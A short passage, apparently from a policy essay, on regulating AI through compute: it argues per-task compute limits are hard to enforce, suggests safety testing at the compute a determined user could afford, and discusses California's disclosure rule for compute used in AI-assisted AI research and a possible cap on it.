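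The compute spent on a single task is more relevant to capability, but users and developers can change it at any time, so a legal threshold for it would be hard to enforce. Regulators could instead require developers to test their models with as much compute per task as a determined user could afford. A low score on a test that limited the model to short answers would then not be enough to show that the model is safe.

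Developers also use their own models to do AI research, often before releasing them. California's disclosure rule for the compute used for this research, as reported by CalMatters, sets no limit, and there is little public data for choosing one. The Governor also wants the power to cap the use of AI to develop more powerful AI, and the state would need these disclosures before it could decide where to set the cap.
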